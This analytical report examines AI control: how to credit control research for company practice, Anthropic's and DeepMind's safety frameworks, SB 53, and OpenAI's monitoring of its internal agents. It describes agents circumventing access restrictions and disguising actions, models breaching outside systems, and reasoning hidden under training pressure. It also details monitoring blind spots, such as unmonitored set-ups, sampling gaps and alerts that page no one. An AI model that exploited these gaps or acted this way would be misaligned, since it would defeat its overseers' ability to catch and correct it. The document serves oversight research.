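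Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the Comroe and Dripps method on the intensive care of newborn babies, but could not. They were partly responding to *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (Smith, 1987), which had called the original study unscientific and asked for bigger and better ones. One problem was that Comroe and Dripps had left out details such as how they chose their physicians and counted the votes. Independent reviewers also failed to reproduce their choices of key articles, picking an average of 8.4 from each list, compared with Comroe and Dripps's 6.7.

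A deeper problem was deciding which research was "essential" to an advance. One of the advances that Grant and colleagues studied was giving steroids to women at risk of premature labour to help the baby's lungs mature. Doctors had known about the treatment for some time, but it came into general use only after researchers combined the results of several trials. Counting the statistical method for combining trials as essential leaves no obvious place to stop adding research to the list, but excluding it omits what finally changed practice.

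Grant and colleagues switched to a more mechanical method. They followed citations back through four generations of articles, keeping the most cited at each step, and found that between 2 and 21 per cent of the research behind five advances was basic. They cautioned against reading too much into those figures, but the earlier method had given 62 per cent, which suggests that such percentages depend a great deal on the method.

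A history of AI control could go wrong in the same ways. If it starts with Redwood's 2023 paper, almost everything that companies now do to guard against their own agents looks like a result of that paper, because it came later. Redwood's work looks more like one step in a long series if the history begins with Bostrom's tripwires, or with the measures that banks and spy agencies take against disloyal staff. Counting papers also gives researchers more of the credit than counting changes to a company's software, which favours its security engineers. The steroid case also suggests that a method and the event that gets people to use it may come from different places. Control researchers might have supplied a method that companies ignored until an alarming incident or a cheap tool led them to adopt it.

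### Counting credit in months

One way round these difficulties is to stop asking what was essential and ask how much later the same thing would have happened anyway. Counterfactual credit is the difference a piece of research made compared with what would have happened without it. If a company would eventually have monitored its agents in any case, the research deserves credit for the serious incidents that monitoring stopped in the extra months:

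Credit = months brought forward × sessions a month × coverage × chance that a session is serious × chance of catching and stopping it

A session is one run of an agent on a task, and it is serious if it would do grave harm without intervention. The last term covers only monitored sessions and combines the monitor's recall with the chance that staff act in time. Even if the monitor flags every serious session, the term is only one half when staff respond too late in half the cases.

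With numbers invented for illustration, suppose that research led a company to begin monitoring six months early. Its agents run 10 million sessions a month, the monitor covers 90 per cent of them, one session in 10 million is serious, and the company catches and stops half of the serious sessions it monitors:

6 × 10,000,000 × 0.9 × 1/10,000,000 × 0.5 = 2.7

The research averted 2.7 serious incidents. If it brought monitoring forward by only one month, it averted 0.45. The monitor is equally good in both cases, so inspecting it would not show which is true. Control borrowed so much from computer security that the research may well have brought monitoring forward by only a few months.

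The company could read the number of sessions and the coverage from its own records, and could use staged attacks to estimate the chance of catching a serious session. The chance that a session is serious is far less certain. If the true rate is one in a billion, the 2.7 becomes 0.027. Estimating the months brought forward requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and people who agree about everything else can still disagree about that.

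Research may also improve a safeguard without bringing it forward, a benefit that comparing dates alone would miss. Suppose that without the research the company would have started monitoring on the same day, but with a monitor that stopped 40 per cent of serious sessions instead of 50. Over six months the improvement averts 6 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.54 incidents, slightly more than bringing the original monitor forward by a month.

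An average can also obscure how the incidents are distributed. Copies of a scheming model probably share the same aims, so serious sessions may come all together or not at all. An average of 2.7 could mean a 3 per cent chance of averting 90 incidents and a 97 per cent chance of averting none. The company would then usually see nothing happen, and could reasonably doubt that the spending was worthwhile.

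It is hard to prove that a safeguard reduces harm, even if the incidents are independent. In the example, the company would expect six serious incidents in six months without monitoring and 3.3 with it. But an unmonitored company would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time by chance alone. One company's incident count over six months is therefore weak evidence either way. It would be more convincing to have detailed records of individual cases that show what the agent was about to do when somebody stopped it.

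Dividing the credit among several contributors is harder still. The Hindsight investigators hoped to produce an index comparing the value of research with its cost, but could not. More than 80 per cent of their events were used in more than one weapon, and a better weapon usually came from many modest advances that were worth more together than separately. Economists have the same difficulty with civilian research. A report discussed in Social Science Space's *Academic Funding* raises the question of how much value to assign to the decades of government-funded work that Larry Page cited in his patent application for Google's page-ranking method.

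Counterfactual credit doesn't solve this, because the shares may not add up to the total. If the company needed both a control paper and a security team's earlier work to start six months sooner, then without either one there would have been 2.7 more incidents. Each contributor can claim the full 2.7, although monitoring averted only 2.7 in total. If either would have been enough without the other, neither gets any credit. The measure works for judging whether one piece of research was worth doing, but not for ranking contributions.

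The total can also be negative, as Kulveit warned. If a company gives its agents wider permissions because it has a monitor, any serious incidents that result must be subtracted from the total.

### Where attribution goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to assume that the research caused the practice because it came first. Agents became far more capable after 2023. That alone would have given researchers a reason to write about safeguards and companies a reason to adopt them, even if the two groups had never spoken. Hindsight found that most technology followed a problem somebody had already defined, which suggests that a need often drives both research and practice.

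The distinctive features of a company's safety measures are better evidence than the dates it adopted them. Any competent security team would think of logging what an agent does, but it would be less likely to ask whether a monitor might cover for another copy of itself, because human guards aren't copies of the people they watch. If a company tests for that, the idea probably came from control research, perhaps at second or third hand. Comparing companies would also help. If those with close ties to control researchers adopted such measures no sooner than those with none, the research probably had little effect on the timing.

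Citations are a poor guide to whether research has changed practice. A company's researchers may cite a paper out of courtesy or because a reviewer asked them to, and they may also take an idea from a colleague without citing anyone. The Hindsight teams found that turning science into technology, and putting that technology to use, relied heavily on personal contact. For AI control, interviews, hiring records and internal design documents are therefore more informative than bibliographies.

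Companies restricted access, reviewed changes to their code and kept logs long before anyone spoke of AI control, so a company that now lists these measures under that heading may have changed only its vocabulary. Researchers, for their part, may be tempted to count every sensible security measure as a success for their field. Finding out when each measure began, and what changed after the company heard of the research, helps avoid both mistakes. For example, requiring code review for human engineers is an old practice, but extending it to AI agents on the assumption that the reviewing model might be colluding with them would be a real change.

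Most of what is known about safeguards inside AI companies comes from the companies, which have reasons to look careful. Control researchers also have reasons to believe that their work mattered. Each of the three historical studies reached a verdict that suited the people behind it. The study for the Department of Defense found that programmes the department had financed produced more than 85 per cent of the new knowledge in its weapons, and the department said it would keep requesting the money. The study for the National Science Foundation found that innovation begins with the kind of research the foundation funds. Comroe, who first presented the heart surgery work while accepting a prize from physiologists, reported that "physiologists can be proud of their contributions to medical science". These interests don't make the findings false, but they are a good reason to want a check by somebody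 with less to gain.

Keeping insiders out doesn't solve the problem, though, because outsiders may get less information. The Hindsight planners used government staff partly because they expected laboratories to be less open with a contractor, and an outsider who wants to study an AI company's monitoring has even more trouble getting access. Records made at the time for another purpose help, if the outsider can see them. In at least three of the weapons programmes, development began after assurances that the necessary science and technology already existed, but when the Hindsight teams dated the events, they found that it had not. Somebody with access to an AI company's logs could similarly check its claim that it monitored its agents before a certain release.

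Finally, all three studies began with successes and worked backwards. The Hindsight teams looked only at research they knew had been used, and accepted that this might cause serious omissions. Such a study can show how useful research came about, but not how often similar research goes unused. Studying AI control risks the same error, since people are curious about its influence largely because it seems to have had some. AI control alone would be poor evidence about theory-led research in general without a comparison to ideas of about the same age that companies did not adopt.

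Some of Grant's colleagues at Brunel University proposed working forwards instead, starting with research from 20 years earlier and following what became of it. Somebody could do this for control on a smaller scale. If Shlegeris wrote down his list of about forty measures in April 2025, it would make a fair sample, because he would have chosen them before anyone knew which ones companies would adopt.

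## What do company policies and the law now say about control?

AI companies describe how they intend to manage the worst risks from their models in frontier safety policies. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies wrote the early versions largely with human misuse in mind, such as a terrorist asking a model for help with a weapon. They later added safeguards against the model itself, tentatively at first.

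Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 2.0, from February 2025, was an early example. The company set two thresholds for a model's ability to scheme. A model reaches the lower one when it understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that the company could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind proposed to respond with an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. A model reaches the higher threshold when the company could not rule this out even with that monitoring, and the company had not settled on a response. Both thresholds concern whether a model could undermine control rather than whether it wants to, which is how Redwood Research reasons. Google DeepMind called this an initial approach.

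In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a full written argument about one model, Claude Opus 4. The report was meant as practice for obligations that the company's own policy might later impose. Fabien Roger, a speaker at the first ControlConf, was a co-author. By February 2026, Anthropic had rewritten its policy and made such reports a regular commitment, and it expected to publish one every three to six months.

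### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

A company can argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that it would not try to cause one, or that safeguards would stop it. Anthropic's reports use all three arguments, but how much they rely on each has changed.

In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) made three key claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The first two claims are about ability and the third is about motive. Anthropic also relied on monitoring and security, which it called "incomplete but nontrivial", but it did not make a key claim about either.

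The pilot owed somewhat more to control than the count suggests. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 could do a harmful task alongside an ordinary one without being obvious. When the model reasoned in writing, it could not keep the harmful task out of its reasoning. So "cannot" partly meant "cannot get past a monitor", and control researchers study whether models can do that. Anthropic expected this to change, and wrote that models in the fairly near future might be able to deliberately subvert many of its tests and safeguards.

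Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the whole company rather than one model, though its analysis of sabotage focuses on Claude Opus 4.6. Its four claims on sabotage are again all about the model. Two concern the model's motives, one based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and the other on the results of its alignment assessment. The other two concern the model's abilities: it could not undermine that assessment, and it was limited both in reasoning without leaving a written trace and in doing long tasks independently. Anthropic discussed its safeguards separately, after the case about the model.

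The same document explains why safeguards would have to matter more later. Anthropic would consider catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if people closely reviewed everything a model did. If models did major technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do, it would consider such sabotage highly plausible, depending on the models' goals and how well the company monitored them. Anthropic was already using Opus 4.6 widely for research, training and security work, in some cases with no human operator.

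By August 2026 safeguards had a formal place in the argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month has eight numbered claims on misalignment, and two of them, Claims 5 and 6, are about whether the company would prevent the harm. Anthropic sorted misalignment by whether it already had reason to believe it existed, and by whether it would appear across a wide range of situations ("pervasive") or only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). For each type, it used the same formula:

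Risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

A post on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, matches the claims to the parts of the formula:

| Type of misalignment | Chance and harm | Share that safeguards fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Known | High chance, since Anthropic has seen examples; low expected harm | Low |
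| Unknown and pervasive | Very low chance; no estimate of the harm | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low expected harm | Low |

A model that schemed throughout its work would belong in the middle row, where Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The estimate for that row is low mostly because Anthropic judges such a model very unlikely to exist. Redwood wanted companies to be safe without relying on that judgement. Anthropic has therefore given control a larger role in its argument, but does not rely on it for the case that control researchers had in mind.

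Anthropic puts more weight on safeguards in cases of known and context-dependent misalignment that could do reversible damage. It reasons that a model would probably have to try many times to cause serious harm, that a monitor would be watching many of the attempts, and that staff would detect at least one and stop the rest. If, to use invented numbers, a monitor watched half the attempts and caught half of those, the company would have a 25 per cent chance of catching a single attempt but about a 94 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten.

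That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that knew which activity went unmonitored could make all ten attempts there. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic admitted that its monitoring misses some agent activity in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict. Repeated chances to catch a model also don't help if one success does irreversible harm, as when a model copies its own weights to an outside computer. Anthropic therefore argues separately that it would detect and contain an escape. Mowshowitz was not convinced that it could reliably do so with future models.

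### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic called the risk "very low" in both October 2025 and February 2026. In its April update for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic kept the rating but said the risk was higher than for earlier models. It had seen that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively tried to obscure what they had done. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary in another model's documentation to describe alignment risk as "very low" instead of "low". Seven weeks later, it raised the rating to "low".

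Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company had disclosed three of them before the August report came out. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

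One of Anthropic's supporting arguments drew on models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned, which misbehaved in obvious ways. The company inferred that misalignment on that scale would be unlikely to arise by accident and easy to notice if it did. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic became less confident of this after the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported a rating of "very low". It chose "low" because it had become less sure of those arguments. That is a sensible response to a surprise, but nobody outside the company can tell how large the change was, because neither rating has a number attached. In the pilot, Anthropic had said it understood the ways a catastrophe might happen too poorly to agree on a probability.

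Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a hidden behaviour trained into a model, as "low". Mowshowitz pointed out that the overall risk therefore couldn't be "very low", since the total can't be lower than one of its parts. He would have been inclined to call it "medium", though he agreed that a near-term catastrophe was unlikely.

### What critics made of the argument

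Most of the August argument depends on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses the term for the ability to undermine the oversight it relies on, for instance by planning without leaving a trace in the chain of thought. Nobody has caught a model scheming, which is good evidence that none is scheming if models lack this ability, but very weak evidence if they have it. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

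In another invented example, a model is trying to cause harm, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it has strong covert capabilities. Without them, it gets past the alignment tests 5 per cent of the time and the monitor 10 per cent of the time. With them, the figures are 50 and 90 per cent. On average, the tests fail 9.5 per cent of the time and the monitor 18 per cent. Multiplying these averages gives a 1.7 per cent chance that both fail, but the correct figure is about 5 per cent because both tend to fail on the same models. Most of that 5 per cent comes from the one-in-ten chance that Claim 1 is wrong.

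Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 comes largely from tests, and Mowshowitz objected that a model with covert capabilities might recognise a test. He also noted that if training rewards or punishes a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to leave out anything incriminating. Anthropic had admitted in the pilot that some pressure of this kind affected Opus 4, and said it had moved away from the practice in newer models. In August it disclosed that it had nevertheless accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the process that calculates rewards, in an estimated 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for Mythos 5. It believed that this had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning.

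Mowshowitz objects to Claim 6 on the grounds that if a model were pervasively misaligned and nobody knew, the safeguards would already have missed it, so there is little reason to expect them to prevent the harm. This goes slightly too far, since a company could fail to recognise a model's aims and still block the harmful action by restricting what the model can reach. But Anthropic would need to show that such restrictions hold against its most capable models, and it did not claim that with much confidence.

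Claim 7 is that Anthropic has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. Anthropic lists eight, including poor effort on safety research, secret flaws planted in code, escape, and copies of a model running unnoticed inside the company. The LessWrong post calls the supporting argument unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried its best to think of others. Mowshowitz thought a company could not infer much about unforeseen dangers from its answers to those it had already considered. The pilot had listed a ninth, which is in neither 2026 list: a model leaking its developer's secrets to harm the developer. Anthropic said this was the one it could least rule out, though also the furthest from a catastrophe.

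The scope has also narrowed in another way. Anthropic's February definition of sabotage included damage a model does to safety research "inadvertently". According to Mowshowitz, the August analysis leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. He thought this was the wrong lesson to draw from the events at OpenAI, where most of the damage he saw was a side effect of agents pursuing other goals. The exclusion also leaves out what Wentworth calls "slop", so a low rating in August does not answer Wentworth's objection.

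These criticisms show that the risk rating still depended mainly on judgements about the models. If those judgements changed, Anthropic would have to revise the rating even if its monitors worked as before. The criticisms don't show that the risk was high. METR, which reviewed only the report's text, questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

### Safety cases for training

Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace to industries where failures can kill people (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In their account, a safety case is about whether a system is safe enough to deploy. But AI agents can now do damage while still in training or testing.

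In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. In September it published a statement on safety cases for training.

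A safety case for training has to rely more on safeguards than a safety case for release does. A model's abilities, and perhaps its motives, change during training, so tests of last week's version may not apply to this week's. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Model 2, an internal model that it does not plan to release. It held a formal review before its own staff could use the model widely, and started with a limited deployment in places with better controls. But most or all of the evidence in such a review comes from earlier versions of the model. A sandbox that holds against a much stronger model than the current one avoids this problem, so control has a clearer role in training than in a decision about release.

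OpenAI's statement is still weaker evidence of adoption than a completed safety case would be. Readers could check how much a completed case relies on each safeguard and what would make the company stop the run.

### What companies have to do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds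 of incident count, including a model evading its developer's control.

The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal risk every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Each violation can cost the developer up to $1 million.

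That definition of a reportable incident is close to what control researchers mean by catching a model in the act. It also partly addresses Kulveit's worry that only a company's safety team would ever learn of an attempted sabotage. The state would now learn of a serious case, though the public might not.

SB 53 does not require companies to run a monitor, however. It requires a company to describe its approach and follow it, so any legal duty to monitor depends largely on what the company wrote. This gives companies a reason to keep their legal framework modest and put more ambitious practices in other documents. OpenAI (2026) openly separates the two. Its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, while its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how it meets legal requirements. The governance framework applies to released models and "in some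 cases" to internal ones, for risks from circumventing oversight.

Anthropic's February report likewise leaves SB 53 to separate compliance documents. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, alleges that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, a complaint Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Calvin is right, the most detailed public account of safeguards on internal agents is in documents that Anthropic is free to rewrite. He also pointed out that the company had already dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about the risk.

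European law is less specific about internal use. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, including those that arise during development, and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, whose signatories agree to analyse the risk of losing control of a model. But the Act mainly governs models placed on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers generally excluded purely internal use but added that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. It is therefore unclear how far the Act applies to a model like Model 2, which SB 53 covers as soon as Anthropic's staff use it.

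Some company commitments are promises about the future. Anthropic's policy sets a goal, called "eyes on everything", of keeping logs of all critical AI development and having AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, among other things. Anthropic counts its AI systems as insiders, along with its employees. It plans to reach this goal by the time its models can greatly accelerate AI research. AI control borrowed this approach from insider-threat security, and it now appears in a company policy, although SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to adopt it.

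Other passages describe what a company believes it is already doing, and the company can be honestly mistaken. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a safeguard Anthropic deployed in May 2025 did not run on some of its traffic until April 2026. That safeguard was meant to prevent human misuse, but a monitor for misaligned agents could fail in the same way.

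The law gives companies some reason to be accurate. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including those in voluntary reports. Anthropic also had to describe its risks to investors when it applied to sell shares in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company stated in that filing that its monitoring did not cover every internal deployment and might miss subtle misbehaviour.

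Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act sets a minimum for coverage or recall. OpenAI has asked the US Congress for stricter national rules, with mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such rules could apply from the first day of internal deployment if Congress tied them to a model's abilities rather than its release.

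## What monitoring do AI companies run on their own agents?

OpenAI began monitoring its internal coding agents around October 2025, a few months before SB 53 took effect. It described the system publicly in March 2026 and has published several updates since. Google DeepMind has published a plan and some results from a prototype, and Anthropic discusses its monitoring in its risk reports. Nearly all the figures come from the companies.

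### OpenAI's first monitor

In March, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, to monitor its internal coding agents (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). After each session ended, the model read it, including the agent's chain of thought, its commands and their results. Within 30 minutes, the model assigned the session a category and a severity level, and suspicious cases went to staff.

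In five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised moderate alerts, and OpenAI's red team caused many of these. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

That works out at about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read. In one case, an agent that had been refused access tried several ways round the restriction and disguised some of its actions before settling on an approach that complied. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this. Rewording them made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

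The absence of any top-level alert is harder to interpret. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which for 10 million sessions is 3 in 10 million. But this limit covers only cases the monitor would recognise. If the monitor caught one in ten of the cases that warrant a top-level alert, the limit on their true rate would rise to 3 in a million, and if it caught none, there would be no limit.

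OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in ordinary traffic. It reported that the monitor had flagged every session that employees had separately reported, but this is weak evidence because employees report only what they notice. The monitor also got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several respects.

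Less than 0.1 per cent of the traffic went unmonitored, hence the figure of 99.9 per cent coverage. But 0.1 per cent of 10 million sessions is still 10,000. The unmonitored sessions came mainly from custom or local set-ups, so a model that could recognise such a set-up would have some idea of when it was unmonitored.

### From coding agents to everything with tools

The 99.9 per cent figure applied only to internal coding traffic. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports a lower estimate for a broader category. METR estimated that between 75 and 94 per cent of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was "eligible" for monitoring. Both figures may be right, since they count different traffic at different times. METR also found that some eligible traffic had probably gone unreviewed.

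OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools. It had concentrated on internal deployment and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. The July attack on Hugging Face began during security evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the company's later disclosures.

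The company then widened its coverage in steps. In the table, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are successive OpenAI models, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI said it monitored or required staff to monitor |
|---|---|
| March | More than 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic |
| August | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol; all use of Astra with tools |
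| October | All reinforcement learning, evaluations and use with tools, for models at least as capable as Astra; all internal Codex traffic; most work by models it rated above GPT-5.5 Thinking |
| November | All internal deployments that use tools |

The October entry relies on reports by Diario TI and The Tribune (*OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*) about OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, posted on October 29, 2026. The November entry comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which also lists safeguards that block actions. The word "most" in the October entry allowed for some unmonitored work by fairly capable models. The November claim has no such exception, but it covers only internal deployment, whereas the October list included training and evaluation.

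Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of computing power. In August OpenAI said its monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much inference compute (the computing power used to run models) as the work being monitored. If the monitored work took up a quarter of a company's computing, monitoring would add about 5 per cent to the total.

Redwood Research had guessed that control might eventually take 10 per cent of a company's resources, and OpenAI's figure suggests that a company may be willing to commit something of that order. But OpenAI published the figure a month after its agents had attacked another company, so it is weak evidence of what a company would commit without such an incident.

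### What happens to an alert

The October system has four layers and spends more computing power at each one. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes them in order:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened in any case the reviewer has flagged.
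4. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the agent's transcript with evidence from outside it, such as network logs.

OpenAI sets the probes to raise too many alarms rather than too few. To check the probes, it also sends the reviewing model a random 5 per cent of the activity they clear. If the probes wrongly cleared 200 cases, about ten would turn up in that sample, which would be enough to reveal a blind spot, but the other 190 would not be reviewed. All internal Codex traffic and all activity in the most advanced training runs go straight to the reviewing model, which is more expensive to run than the probes.

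The timing has also improved. In March, the 30 minutes were counted from the end of a session, which is late for an agent that works all day. By October, the reviewer was checking Codex at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarised its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

Involving people takes longer. NDTV Profit reports that the most urgent alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, but only where the company has paging switched on. Diario TI explains that there were too many false alarms to page staff at all hours about every alert. Only alerts from the most advanced training runs could page staff at night. For most other work, OpenAI paged staff only during working hours, and it had switched paging off for internal Codex traffic.

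OpenAI therefore claimed complete coverage of its internal coding agents at a time when a serious alert about one of them would not have paged anyone. Somebody might still have found the alert later, which may be soon enough to fix a flaw in code but would be too late if the agent had already copied a model's weights to an outside computer.

Pausing agents automatically would reduce the dependence on people. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a monitor that could pause sessions of one long-running internal model and alert the user. The user then decided whether to continue, despite having an interest in finishing the task. In August, OpenAI told its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a critical alert was false. By October, some critical alerts could pause work automatically,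 and OpenAI was building a safeguard that would also pause work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

There is some evidence that staff act on what the monitors find. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* alongside six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides what to include. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) said that the company also tracked misalignment flags during training and used them in decisions about training runs.

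### Reading a model's reasoning

Much of this monitoring depends on a model's chain of thought reflecting what it is doing reasonably accurately. An OpenAI study from March 2025, summarised in The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, showed that training can easily make the chain of thought unreliable. Researchers had GPT-4o monitor a stronger reasoning model during training. The stronger model often wrote openly about cheating on its tasks. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to leave them out but kept cheating.

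OpenAI now tries not to train its models to hide things from the monitors. If a monitor flags something during training, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. The drawback is that the model can be rewarded for behaviour that OpenAI knows is bad.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. This makes it harder to interpret an encouraging result in Astra's system card, the technical document released with it. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. The simplest explanation is that Astra behaves better, but the monitor may also have missed more of its misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 80 per cent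 of Sol's misbehaviour and 40 per cent of Astra's, it would raise half as many flags for Astra even if both models misbehaved equally often. Without figures for the share of each model's misbehaviour that the monitor catches, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall reflects better behaviour.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its AI Control Roadmap on 18 June 2026. eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* (2026) describes it as an internal framework of monitoring, access controls and blocking for agents that work inside Google's infrastructure. The company treats these agents as potential insider threats, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). It published the roadmap partly to help other AI companies, according to Kahn's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (2026).

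The roadmap sorts the possible harms into three groups: loss of control, such as a model setting up a hidden, unmonitored copy of itself; sabotage of work, especially safety research; and direct harm, such as stealing model weights. Sabotage is close to what Shlegeris and Wiblin called chronic harm, which a plan designed only for sudden disasters would leave out.

Google DeepMind intends to strengthen its safeguards as models become more capable. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* describes four levels of monitoring, matched to how well a model can evade detection, and three levels of response, matched to how well it can carry out an attack. The responses include alerts after the fact, limits on access and the ability to shut a model down. Both scales depend on a model's capabilities rather than its goals, as did the thresholds in the company's 2025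 framework.

The company also built a prototype monitor that reviewed coding agents' work after the fact, and ran it on a million tasks. The misbehaviour it found looked like overzealousness rather than malice. OpenAI had reached much the same conclusion about its own agents. Because the two companies have different models, their agreement makes it more credible that overzealousness is the usual problem at present. It is much weaker evidence that scheming is absent, because both monitors could miss a careful schemer for the same reasons.

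The evidence that Google monitors its agents today comes from an interview, not from the prototype run on a million tasks. Flynn, a vice-president for security, told Fortune that some of the roadmap was "in production" and named access control, detection and chain-of-thought monitoring. Google would have access controls with or without a roadmap, so the monitoring is the more informative part of his answer. He also said that a significant amount was "in place and underway", which leaves unclear how much was finished.

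*Google Launches AI Control Roadmap to Address Autonomous Agent Risks*, a brief summary on the security news aggregator ThreatCluster, lists coverage, recall and time to response as the roadmap's performance measures. Figures on those measures for the production systems would be much better evidence than Flynn's description.

### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's risk reports describe monitoring that reviews internal use after a delay. The company claims less coverage than OpenAI does. It acknowledged gaps in both its August 2026 report and its filing for investors, and complete logging of critical AI development was still a goal.

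Delayed review works better against reversible harms that take a model many attempts than against a single irreversible act. It matters more when no person is following the work, as in some of Anthropic's uses of Opus 4.6, because the review may be the first time anyone checks what the model did.

Meta and xAI are harder to judge. SB 53 probably requires both to publish a safety framework, but a company can publish one without having a working monitor. An OpenAI researcher wrote in March 2026 that, as far as they knew, other companies seemed to be doing worse on monitoring. A competitor's impression is weak evidence, and a company may have a good monitor that it has chosen not to describe.

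The next table uses the eight kinds of evidence set out earlier, from citing the research (1) to a measured reduction in harm (8).

| Company | Level of adoption | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 (covers most activity), with some evidence for 6 (staff act on alerts) and 7 (outsiders check it) | Company figures, published cases and an outside test | Recall is unknown, and the outside test predates the October system |
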